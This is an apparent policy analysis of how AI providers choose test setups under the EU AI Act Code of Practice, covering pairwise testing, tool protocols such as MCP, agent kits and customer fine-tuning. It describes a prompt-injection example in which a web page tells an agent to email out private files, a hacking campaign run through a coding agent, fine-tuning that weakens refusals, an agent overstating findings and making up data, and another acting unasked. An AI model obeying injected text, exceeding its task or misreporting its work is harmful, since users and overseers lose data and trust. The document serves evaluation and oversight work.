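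Providers will find it increasingly hard to defend a low token budget as state-of-the-art elicitation, since AISI has acknowledged that its own limit of 2.5 million tokens understates what leading models can do. A provider could instead test at several budgets and give the success rate at each in its Model Report, where Measure 7.3(1)(e) already requires it to explain how it elicited the model. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a provider found that each doubling added 5 points, and the success rate was still rising at its largest budget, it could estimate that an attacker with eight times that budget would score about 15 points higher. It would also have to allow for falling prices, because a criminal group may be able to afford a budget a year or two after release that only a government could afford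 at first.

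## Choosing a few setups to stand for many

The provider already has far too many setups to test, and testing at several token budgets multiplies them. Suppose customers can connect a model to any of twenty tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment function. Each tool can be on or off, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Five scaffolds and four token budgets bring the total to almost 21 million. The provider therefore has to pick a few reference integrations, which are setups that stand for many others.

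### Covering every pair of settings

Software testers often deal with this through pairwise testing, in which every combination of any two settings appears in at least one test. For a browser and a payment function, at least one test has both on, one has both off, one has only the browser on, and one has only the payment function on. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, but each test covers one combination for every pair, so few tests are needed.

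With twenty tools, eight tests are enough to try every pair of tools in all four on/off combinations. The tester leaves every tool off in one test and switches each tool on in four of the other seven, choosing a different four for each tool. Any two groups of four out of seven overlap, so any two tools are on together at least once. Because the groups differ, each tool is also on at least once without the other. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so the same design works for up to 35 tools. Seven tests would be enough for only 15, by a formula that *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* credits to Kleitman and Spencer and, independently, to Katona. For ten tools the formula gives six tests, the same minimum as in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026).

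The reduction in tests is even larger when each factor has more than two settings. Bryce, Lei and colleagues give the example of 20 factors with five settings each, where as few as 45 tests can cover every pair, out of about 95 trillion combinations. They also point out that the tester needs to know only the parameters and their possible values, not how the software works. This suits a model provider, which rarely sees its customers' code. But the provider needs a complete list of tools, which won't include any invented after release.

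Pair coverage can also miss harm that needs three things together. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page telling any agent that reads it to email out private files. To follow them, the agent needs a browser, access to the files and an email account. In the eight-test design, the browser might be on in tests 2, 3, 4 and 5, the files in 2, 6, 7 and 8, and email in 3, 4, 6 and 7. Each pair of these tools appears in at least one test, but no test has all three, so the theft can't happen in any of them.

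In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker describe methods for finding failures that occur only when several components interact, and say that better algorithms have made it practical to test combinations larger than pairs. Larger combinations take more tests, though. According to NIST, the US standards institute, covering every combination of three settings takes eight tests for four on/off factors. For twenty tools it takes at least 16, because covering every pair of settings among the other nineteen takes eight tests with any given tool on and eight more with it off.

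An ordinary program usually fails every time it runs with the same faulty combination, but an AI model may do something harmful in one run out of a hundred. The provider would then need about 300 runs of that setup for a 95 percent chance of seeing the harm at least once. A pairwise design also tests a calculator with a map as much as a command line with a list of stolen passwords. It spreads tests well over a known set of tools, but someone still has to judge which combinations matter.

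### Four selection rules

A provider could choose its reference integrations by strength, popularity, risk scenario or variety.

The case for testing with the strongest available setup is that a model that can't do something dangerous with the best scaffold, the right tools and a large budget probably can't do it with less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers disclosed with the elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, for example, reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and results from five attempts in some of its tests on weapons. But no scaffold is strongest for every model and task, and switching on all twenty tools may only make the model perform worse. A strong setup can also hide accidents that a weaker one could cause. For example, a scaffold that drops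 the start of a long conversation might lose the instruction to ask before deleting anything, while the best scaffold would keep it.

Testing the most widely used setups covers the conditions in which most people use the model. The Code's glossary partly supports this approach, since it includes widely used versions of a model among those that count in risk assessment. But a setup's popularity is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. The setups that matter most for cyber offence may belong to a few criminals. A new model also has no users yet, so the provider has to guess which setups will be popular from how people used earlier models. Even if the provider guesses well and tests three setups that account for 90 percent of 100 million daily tasks, 10 million tasks a day still run in untested setups.

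If the provider chooses setups from risk scenarios, each test covers a way of causing harm. For a scenario involving an attack on a hospital network, the provider needs a practice network and the tools an attacker would use. This rule fits Article 55 best, because the Article concerns systemic risk rather than typical use. Its weakness is that the provider writes the scenarios, so the tests miss any danger it has not thought of.

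Spreading tests across types of setup is a partial remedy. The types could differ in what the agent can affect, how long it runs, whether a person approves its actions, how many agents work together and who controls the safeguards. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a client developer adds guardrails and specialist knowledge. A provider that tests only with its own guardrails would learn little about a system that has different ones. However, one setup may represent its type badly. Testing an agent that adjusts office heating reveals little about one that controls a chemical plant, though both control equipment.

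### The four rules applied to one model

Suppose a provider plans to sell access to a model through its API and keep the weights closed. It has written scenarios for cyber offence and loss of control. It expects most use to come from coding agents, including its own, followed by chat with web search and by customer-service agents.

| Rule | Reference integrations it would choose | Something it would miss |
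|---|---|---|
| Strongest setup | Coding agent with the best scaffold, the largest budget and few refusals | Mistakes by a cheap customer-service agent |
| Most widely used | Provider's own coding agent as sold; chat with web search; customer-service agent that can issue refunds | Criminals' private software |
| Risk scenarios | Agent with hacking tools on a practice network; coding agent that runs for days with access to cloud accounts | An office assistant that leaks private files |
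| Spread across types | Office assistant with a browser, files and email; agent that controls simulated equipment; fifty copies trading in a simulated market | A much better scaffold for a type already on the list |

Together, the rules produce nine setups. The provider could merge two by giving the strongest coding agent the hacking tools, which leaves eight. It could also test the refund agent and the chat product with smaller budgets, since neither is likely to be the most capable form of the model.

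If the provider could test only four setups, it should probably start with the two from its risk scenarios and make each as strong as it can. The office assistant and the trading market would be good choices for the others, because they differ most from the coding agents. The trading market is also the only setup that resembles the battery-trading start-up. Testing it might reveal that copies of the model tend to sell at the same time, even if nobody at the provider had thought of batteries.

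The Code doesn't impose any of these rules. Appendix 3.2 sets a minimum but lets the provider use equivalent setups. A provider that dropped the refund agent would need to explain which of the remaining setups represented it.

### What the Code requires for untested setups

Appendix 3.1 keeps the second draft's requirement of external validity, which means results must also hold outside the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest documenting how the test differs from real conditions and how diverse the test environments are. The latter favours testing a range of setups. A provider can't assume that one setup represents another just because both use a command line.

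A reference integration is a deliberate simplification, and the provider must show that it is close enough to the systems it represents. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers search their safety cases for simplifications and assess whether each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. For the market simulation, the provider might write that fifty copies stand for several hundred, that simulated prices respond to trades as real ones do, and that no person can stop a trade. A reader could then challenge each assumption separately.

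Realism can conflict with the other qualities that Appendix 3.1 requires. Evaluations must also have internal validity, meaning their results are accurate within the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce those results. An evaluator who lets an agent browse the live web gets realistic pages but can't run the same test twice. Davis and colleagues cite an earlier warning that the more components an evaluation controls, the worse it becomes at validating real systems. A provider can run some tests in a fixed copy of the web and a few on the live web, with suitable precautions, and report how much the results differ.

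The Code addresses setups that nobody thought to choose mainly through the open-ended testing required by Measure 3.2. An evaluator might give the office assistant a vague goal, change its tools during the test and follow up anything odd. The Code doesn't specify how much of this a provider must do, but Appendix 3.4 requires enough time to design, debug, run and analyse evaluations, and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. If a team spent 18 of those 20 days building and debugging eight setups, it would have two left to run them and analyse the results, and would probably cut back on the open-ended testing first.

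The safety margin has to cover whatever is still untested. Under Measure 4.1, it must allow for changes in the sources of risk, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that people may get around. The examples of errors are under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and providers can use that historical accuracy to calculate part of the margin.

Suppose a provider's dangerous tier starts at a success rate of 50 percent, and its new model scores 38 percent in the best setup tested. After the provider's last release, outsiders built a scaffold that beat its best score by 9 points on the same tasks. After the release before that, the difference was 14 points. Adding a margin of 9 points to the new model's score gives 47 percent, which is below the boundary, while adding 14 gives 52 percent. The Code doesn't specify which margin to use. Because two releases are very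 little evidence, the provider should use at least the larger margin and treat the model as if it had reached the dangerous tier, or test better setups until it has grounds for a smaller one.

A margin in percentage points only allows for a model being more capable than its score indicates. It can't account for a weak agent that someone connects to a hospital's drug-ordering system, because the danger comes from the agent's access. Such connections belong in the list of conditions that Measure 7.2(2) requires.

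### Identified uses in chemicals law

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH (Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006), has an older method for products with more uses than their maker can examine. A company that makes a hazardous solvent may sell it to paint factories, printers and cleaning firms without seeing how they use it. If the company makes or imports at least 10 tonnes a year, Article 14 generally requires it to assess the solvent's "identified uses". Article 3(26) defines these as uses that the company or anyone else in the supply chain intends, or that an immediate customer has told the company about in writing.

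For these uses, the company writes exposure scenarios. Each one describes conditions that control exposure, such as the ventilation, the gloves and how long a worker may handle the solvent. Under Article 3(37), one scenario can cover several uses, much as a reference integration stands for several products. The company attaches the scenarios to the safety data sheet it sends to customers.

A customer that wants to use the solvent outside those conditions can ask the supplier to add the use. Otherwise, Article 37(4) requires the customer to prepare its own chemical safety report unless an exception applies, such as the one for customers that use less than one tonne a year in total. Someone is therefore usually responsible for assessing an unusual use of a hazardous chemical, even if the manufacturer doesn't know about that use.

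REACH and point (2)(b) of Appendix 3.2 both limit a company's duty partly to what it knows. In REACH, the limit is reasonable because the duty for other uses passes to the customer. The Code doesn't pass that duty on, so no one has to assess the battery traders for systemic risk before they go into operation.

The equivalent of an exposure scenario for an AI model might be a statement that the provider has assessed the model for agents that run for up to eight hours, have no access to industrial equipment and need a person's approval for payments above €200. The software firm behind the refund agent could check its product against those limits in an afternoon. The battery start-up would see immediately that it was outside them.

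Nobody appears to have proposed exposure scenarios for AI models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) draws on REACH, but does so to interpret the AI Act's exemption for research. The nearest proposal is in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, where Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) suggest that model providers build "buffers" into their safety cases for changes customers are likely to make, and tell customers when they are likely to be outside those buffers. They compare these limits to US rules on food additives, which require the manufacturer's label to tell food producers how to stay within safe limits. They would not shift the duty as REACH does, at least at first. They recommend regulating providers and issuing voluntary guidance, and placing duties on some downstream developers only if enough harm occurs despite these measures.

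The analogy with chemicals fails in some important respects. A chemical's effect usually depends on measurable exposure and grows gradually with it, but one extra tool can let an agent do something entirely new. A paint factory can hire a consultant to measure vapour, whereas the battery start-up has no access to the model's weights and may have nobody who could test for loss of control. A criminal group would ignore the limits, so the provider would still have to assess misuse itself.

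### Parts built to assumptions in car safety

Suppliers design many car parts without knowing which vehicle will use them. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about what the rest of the car will do and designs the part to fit them. The carmaker then checks whether those assumptions hold in its vehicle. For example, a supplier might design a brake controller assuming it will receive the wheel speed every 10 milliseconds. If the sensors in a car report only every 50 milliseconds, the carmaker has to change the sensors or have the controller modified and reassessed.

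*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies a similar concept from a related standard, ISO 21448, to software that plans a self-driving car's path. That standard covers dangers that can arise even when nothing has broken, which makes it a closer match for AI. The supplier documents the software's known weaknesses, the conditions that trigger them, and its assumptions about use. The carmaker has to confirm that those assumptions hold for the whole vehicle.

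McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the analysis of an element out of context "similar in concept to evals", the tests that developers run on their models. Barrett and colleagues go further and, citing the car standard, recommend that leading developers supply component safety cases with stated assumptions of use. They tried their method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They examined the risk that the agent might secretly pursue aims of its own. They started from a safety case by Google DeepMind, but found that leading developers don't currently supply such cases for customers to build on.

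For many customers, knowing the provider's assumptions about integration would be more useful than another benchmark score. The robotics company could check the assumption that a person reviews all code before it reaches a robot, without knowing anything about the model's weights. The provider already has to explain these assumptions in the Model Report, so publishing the ones that customers can check would take little extra work.

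But the method works best when a part has a narrow function. McDermid and colleagues warn from experience that it is hard to apply when usage varies greatly, even for something as simple as an electric motor, which might open a window in one car and help steer another. The uses of a language model vary far more. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires a safety case to specify the scope in which it is valid, but recognises that a leading model's setting will often be open-ended use by many people. If the assumptions allow nearly every use, a customer learns little by checking them. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) similarly finds that general-purpose AI can be too complex for established assurance methods, which depend on a specific context.

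Correct assumptions about each part don't guarantee a safe whole either. Davis and colleagues attribute two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, mainly to integration failures. The manufacturer had updated and deployed control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in handling the resulting errors. Aerospace certification now requires evidence from the same level as the fault, so a system-level fault needs a test of the whole system. A model provider can run such tests only on the systems it builds or imitates, so a component safety case would supplement reference integrations, not replace them.

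### Whether more setups are worth the cost

Providers can object that extra setups cost a lot and reveal little, an objection that goes back to the negotiations over the Act. Google (2023) warned against too many overlapping layers of duties for models and, like Microsoft later, preferred rules on systems and their uses. On that view, a provider that builds an imitation of the refund agent repeats the software firm's work and does it less well. Williams and colleagues add that providers probably cannot predict and analyse every risky modification, and that heavy duties could lead them to restrict what customers may build.

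Suppose, using invented figures, that testing one setup means 200 tasks with five runs each, every run uses 50 million tokens, and a million tokens cost the provider $1. Computing would then cost $50,000 for one setup, $400,000 for eight, and about $52 billion for all 1,048,576 combinations of tools. Cost rules out exhaustive testing, but it is a weak objection to testing eight setups, at least for a company that can afford to train a model with systemic risk. Engineers' time may be scarcer than computing power, but providers can save some of that time by sharing test methods and infrastructure, as recital (e) of the Code encourages.

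Under the proportionality principle in recital (c), a provider can also stop testing when another setup could not reasonably change its decision. If a model scores 8 percent in a good agent setup and the dangerous tier starts at 50, even a 30-point error wouldn't put it in that tier. If the model scores 45 percent, one more scaffold could decide whether the provider needs stronger safeguards, and $50,000 is cheap for that test. This reasoning works for capabilities, where the provider has a score and some idea of the likely error. It doesn't justify leaving out the first setup in which a model can control power equipment, however low its scores are elsewhere.

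## Whether publishing agent kits and tool protocols makes their uses foreseeable

Model providers publish agent development kits and support shared protocols that link models to outside tools. A provider may never hear of the customer that first connects its model to power equipment, even though it probably supplied some of the software that made the connection possible. Point (2)(a) of the Code's Appendix 3.2 requires tests to take account of integrations "planned or considered" for the model, so a provider needs to know whether publishing this software counts as considering what people build with it.

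### How a model finds and uses a tool

An agent development kit is software for building agents on a provider's model. It typically contains the loop that passes the model's requests to other programs, a way to add tools, and permission settings. The developer adds instructions and chooses the tools.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 prominent agents, including OpenAI's AgentKit. Customers design an agent on AgentKit's visual canvas. Once the agent is running, an event such as a new email can trigger it without anyone's involvement. Agent-building products like this generally offer guardrails as optional modules.

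A tool protocol is a common format for connecting models to tools. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. Each agent and each tool has to support the protocol only once, whereas connecting 30 agents to 1,000 tools without a common format could take 30,000 separate connectors.

Suppose the online shop in the earlier example puts its order database behind an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. The agent's software gets a list of each tool's name, purpose and required inputs from the server and adds it to the text the model reads. When a shopper asks about a parcel, the model writes a request that names the search tool and the order number. The agent's software passes the request to the server and gives the model the result, and the usual agent loop continues.

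The model takes each tool's description as input, so it can use tools that did not exist when the provider tested it. Since November 2026, servers have also been able to send Claude "skills", written guidance for longer jobs, according to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). When the server's owner updates a skill, the guidance sent to Claude changes. Part of an agent's instructions can therefore come from a company that is neither the model provider nor the downstream provider. Experiments have found that the wording of instructions can greatly change how often a model attempts forbidden actions.

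### Adoption and governance

Developers downloaded MCP's software libraries more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). One developer's automated systems can download the same library many times, so these figures don't show how many people use MCP. Actual use has also grown quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users' tool calls through MCP more than doubled in August 2026, to 98 times their January level.

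Anthropic no longer owns MCP. In December 2025 it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. The fund had 305 members by October 2026. When it launched, The Stack reported that eight companies had each paid $350,000 for influence over the fund's direction, budget and choice of new projects. Five of the eight (Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to groups that have signed the Code.

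The donation makes it harder to treat the protocol as any one provider's publication, but providers still choose whether their products support it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it by the time of the donation, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2025). A company that builds the protocol into its chatbot has plainly considered connecting its model to outside tools, whoever owns the standard.

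### Publication as evidence

Publishing an agent kit is arguably evidence that its uses were foreseeable, because the provider has to think about uses while making it. Some employees decide what kinds of tools the kit supports, how long an agent can run and when it must ask for permission. Others write the tutorials and negotiate with partners. By the time the kit is public, the company has considered at least some of the integrations the kit makes possible, even if its evaluators have not.

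Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, for example, describes how Claude can design and update a merchant's online store through a connection to Shopify. It also announces a connection to Carta, a company that manages share ownership, through which Claude will draft and issue equity. Anthropic could hardly argue later that it had never considered agents that run shops or issue shares.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems offer some support for the argument that publishing agent kits and tool protocols makes their uses foreseeable. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe the guidelines, a disclaimer does not outweigh a provider's other materials. By the same reasoning, a model provider's ban on unattended payments would carry little weight if its own tutorial showed how to build an agent that made them. The guidelines are still a draft and do not cover models as such, so the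 comparison is persuasive but not binding.

Publications vary in what they prove, and the Code does not rank them. One reasonable ranking, from strongest to weakest, is as follows.

| Evidence | Example | What it shows | Probable effect on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own product | The provider's coding agent | The exact scaffold, tools and permissions | Tests must match it |
| Official kit | OpenAI's AgentKit | The scaffold and how independently agents can run | Tests should include an agent built with the kit |
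| Documented example | A tutorial for an agent that pays invoices | A use that someone at the provider has thought through | Match it, or an equivalent, if it bears on a systemic risk |
| Listed connector | An accounting program in the provider's directory | A kind of access, but little about its use | Group it with similar connectors and test one |
| Technical compatibility | Any public MCP server | That a connection is possible | None by itself |

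The second and third rows could arguably be swapped. A tutorial is better evidence that agents will be put to a particular use, but a kit is better evidence of how they will work, because the provider can reproduce its own kit exactly and thousands of agents may share its scaffold.

Listings vary most in how closely the provider has examined them. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 MCP connectors were available for Claude in November 2026. A provider might have negotiated one listing with a partner for months and barely looked at another. The Shopify connection belongs with the documented examples, because Anthropic described what Claude does with it.

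Evidence of this kind also goes out of date. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that the protocol's designers originally pictured a single AI application talking to a program on the same computer. The July 2026 version is for services that spread requests from many users across many servers. So what Anthropic considered in 2024 is a poor guide to what it should consider when it releases a model now.

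### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with tools connected through MCP. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

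Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and, in its shorter account, that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and the authorities, and expanded its detection systems. It concluded that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had fallen substantially and that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale.

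What Anthropic could have foreseen depends on the date. When it published MCP in November 2024, it could have predicted that some people would connect Claude to hacking tools, since the protocol works with almost any software. That prediction would have been too general to determine how to test a model. By June 2025, Anthropic had identified a case in which someone used Claude for break-ins while people still closely directed the work. An attack that needed much less direction was then a foreseeable next step. Anthropic had predicted that such capabilities would keep developing, and its own evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It said the speed of the change at scale stood out.

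Claude Code ranks highest under Appendix 3.2 because it is Anthropic's own product. The attackers' private software is not ranked, because Anthropic had neither planned nor published it. The rule that tests must match the skill of likely attackers covers this gap if one of the provider's risk scenarios includes a state-sponsored group. Anthropic found that the group's custom development had focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities", so evaluators could probably build an equivalent from existing parts without exceptional resources.

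The case shows that a provider can foresee a type of attack months before it knows about the attackers' setup. This supports testing a provider's coding agent with the kinds of tools an attacker would connect, even if no tutorial mentions them. It does not show that Anthropic tested too little, because the Code had been public for only two months when Anthropic detected the campaign, and the Act's grace period for older models was still running.

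After the disclosure on 13 November 2025, no signatory could credibly claim to be unaware that attackers had used a coding agent in this way. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models but thinks the case probably reflects a pattern across leading models. A provider whose new model is similar to the Claude models of 2025 would therefore have to consider this integration under point (2)(b), unless it could exclude a similar use. If the new model is much more capable, the rule on attackers' skill still applies.

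### OpenClaw and the date of knowledge

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published, under another name, in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal and Telegram. Users can give it access to their email, calendars and other accounts. It works with models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, but no model provider built it.

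A careful provider could have foreseen the type of product before its release. Providers were already selling agents that acted on people's behalf, and MCP existed to connect models to services such as email. But the provider could not have known that this particular hobby project would become popular within weeks, or that people would set up a social network for such agents to talk to each other.

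Anthropic knew about the project by late January 2026, because its trademark complaints led Steinberger to rename it. OpenAI was more closely involved. In February, when Steinberger announced he was joining the company, he wrote that OpenAI "already sponsors the project", according to MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would support OpenClaw in a foundation and expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to quickly become a core part of its products, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*.

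OpenClaw would probably have been neither a considered nor a known integration for a model released in early December 2025. For a model released in March 2026, it would have been both at OpenAI and at least known at Anthropic. A provider's best argument for leaving it out would be that its tests included an equivalent setup. A plain scaffold with access to email and a command line might be close enough for measuring capabilities, but it would be less suitable for finding accidents, which can depend on what a particular agent lets the model do unasked. In February 2026, for example, a student reported that his OpenClaw agent had created a dating profile for him without his explicit direction.

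The change from unknown to unavoidable took only three months, so a provider that had fixed its list of test setups in December would have had to revise it before a release in March. A provider that had planned from the start to test a personal assistant with broad access would have had much less to change.

### How many agents a provider has to know about

The survey by Staufer and colleagues suggests that there are few prominent agents for providers to follow, though providers could still object that they cannot follow every hobby project. The researchers began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that could act with some independence, were open to the public and had a large following or an important developer. Almost all of the 30 relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and 20 supported MCP. A team at any of the three companies could read the public documentation for all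 30 in a few weeks.

Staufer and colleagues note that this concentration could make evaluation simpler, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models. Little of that work is public. Only four of the agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The companies that make the underlying models also make all four of these agents. The researchers found no equivalent document for other firms' agents, so users of those agents had to rely mainly on what the model provider had published about the model.

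The survey is less informative about unusual agents because it left out companies' internal systems and agents for a single field, such as legal analysis, and covers only products available by the end of 2025. Even a listed product can have many different uses. HubSpot's Breeze, which runs only on OpenAI's models, lets businesses create agents from templates. OpenAI can learn that Breeze exists and that it mostly works with customer databases and office tools, but even HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which businesses will use it.

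### Whether a general connector shows any particular use

The main objection to treating publication as evidence is that a general connector has no particular purpose. A company that makes USB sockets knows that people will plug things into them, but this hardly means it has considered a medical scanner. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a page by a third-party tracker, listed 78,140 MCP servers on 5 December 2026. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* reported more than 1.1 million public software projects that use a toolkit for language models. If supporting a protocol meant considering everything compatible with it, a provider would have an endless list of integrations to match.

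The objection is right about technical compatibility. If point (2)(a) of Appendix 3.2 already covered every compatible tool, the conditions in point (2)(b) about knowledge and current use would be almost pointless.

The argument that a provider can't foresee uses is much weaker for kits, tutorials and partner lists, because these show particular uses or ways of working. Even a general protocol gives some information about the kinds of access agents may have. Nannini and colleagues argue that the basic compliance task for a company that builds an agent is a full inventory of its external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A model provider can't make that inventory for every customer's agent, but it can make one for its own kit and published examples. The inventory could group actions by type, such as sending messages, running code, spending money and controlling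 machines, so that twenty connectors to different shops may need only one test.

The provider can also find out which tools are popular. Ten packages account for about 65 percent of the installs AgentMarketIndex could measure, although it had no figures for more than two-thirds of the servers. Some less popular tools also matter. On the protocol's own blog, Soria Parra and Delimarsky praise a project that connects agents to robots, from robot dogs to industrial machines. The project may have few users, but anyone who reads the blog knows that people use agents to direct industrial equipment. A provider could reasonably leave the project out of its list of popular tools and still test an agent that controls machines.

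Where compatibility is the only evidence, the connection may still belong in the Model Report, among the foreseeable conditions that Measure 7.2(2) requires.

### The cost to openness

A second objection is that the rule would penalize providers for being open. If every tutorial can become evidence that a provider should have run another test, its lawyers may advise it to publish fewer tutorials. It could also describe its kit in vaguer terms or leave the documentation to outsiders. The same customers would then have less guidance on building agents safely. Disclosing misuse raises the same problem, since a company that reports an attack shows that it knows about the integration involved.

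Providers have strong commercial reasons to keep publishing. A model is worth more to customers who can easily connect it to their own software, and a partnership with Shopify is of little use if nobody knows about it. Not publishing would also give providers limited protection. An integration that the provider has discussed internally is a considered one even without a tutorial, and a popular agent built by outsiders can become a known one. The AI Office can ask for internal documents, which may reveal more than anything on the provider's website.

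The growth of MCP is weak evidence that the Code has not discouraged openness so far. Monthly downloads rose almost eightfold in the year to November 2026, and Anthropic was still announcing new connections that month. But the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and there are no reported cases of it using a kit or tutorial as evidence against a provider. Companies may become more careful if it does.

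The AI Office could reduce the risk by making clear that publishing an example proves the provider considered that use but does not by itself create a separate duty to test it. A provider that published 200 tutorials could then group them by the access they give the agent and test one demanding setup for each group that matters to a systemic risk. It could also state in each tutorial which conditions its tests covered, such as a person approving every payment. Its documentation would then help it defend its choice of tests, which would be harder for a provider that published nothing.

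## Customer fine-tuning through a provider's own service

A provider can see much more of what a customer builds when it sells fine-tuning than when it publishes an agent kit, because the customer sends in training examples and the provider uses them to change the model on its own servers. With an agent kit, the provider may never see what the customer builds.

### From upload to hosted model

Suppose the software firm behind the refund agent wants shorter, politer replies. It collects old conversations, pairs each customer message with the reply the firm would have preferred, and uploads the file. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Training takes minutes or hours. The firm then gets a name for its private version of the model, which it can use through the API, but never receives the weights.

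Providers often leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the model's behaviour. This lets them run many customers' versions on the same equipment. Google charges 1.5 times the normal price for tuned versions of its newer models, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies tasks and a scoring rule instead of example answers. The model tries each task several times, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A scoring rule is harder to screen than example answers because it can reward bad behaviour without containing any harmful text.

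Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes two automated checks. The first scans the training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. The second runs simulated conversations with the model after training and blocks deployment if too many replies are harmful. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as harassment and advice on illegal acts, and blocks models that fail.

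These checks mostly look for offensive or illegal content. The category for illegal acts might catch a model that explains how to hack a network, but none of the 13 categories covers loss of control. A tuned model could pass and still be worse than the original on the risks Article 55 covers.

### Who still offers it

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. OpenAI says it stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. On 14 January 2027 it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with the versions customers have made from them, although some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed only o4-mini for that method, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed an October 2026 shutdown for tuned versions of o4-mini.

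Google is still expanding its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from 20 November 2026. The entry for the more advanced Gemini 4 Neon, dated two days earlier, lists many features but not fine-tuning. Google also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of two older Gemini models. Its guide to that method doesn't mention a safety check, though Google may still run one.

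In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini and several open-weight models as available for fine-tuning, with GPT-5 in a private preview. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of those two models.

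Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers fine-tuning of Amazon's own Nova models and some models from other companies. The only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. When a cloud company tunes another company's model, the cloud company holds the customer's examples, and the model's developer may see nothing. The developer would need an agreement with the cloud company to learn what customers are doing.

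The models that customers can tune are mostly small or older ones, which lowers the risk from fine-tuning services. Providers chose this limit, and the Act does not prevent them from offering their best models for tuning.

### Weaker safeguards from harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer means no harm. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) describes a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo in which training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised the safeguards. The tuned models agreed to write malware and hate speech. Ordinary datasets with no harmful content also weakened the safeguards to some extent. After tuning on one popular general-instruction dataset, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from about 5 percent to over 30 percent.

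A safety check after training may be unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared the safety scores of 150 saved versions, made from two base models and two datasets, to test the effect of factors such as the random seed and the length of training. The scores were inconsistent. OpenAI keeps versions from the last three rounds of training, and customers can use any of them, so checking only the final one could miss a less safe version.

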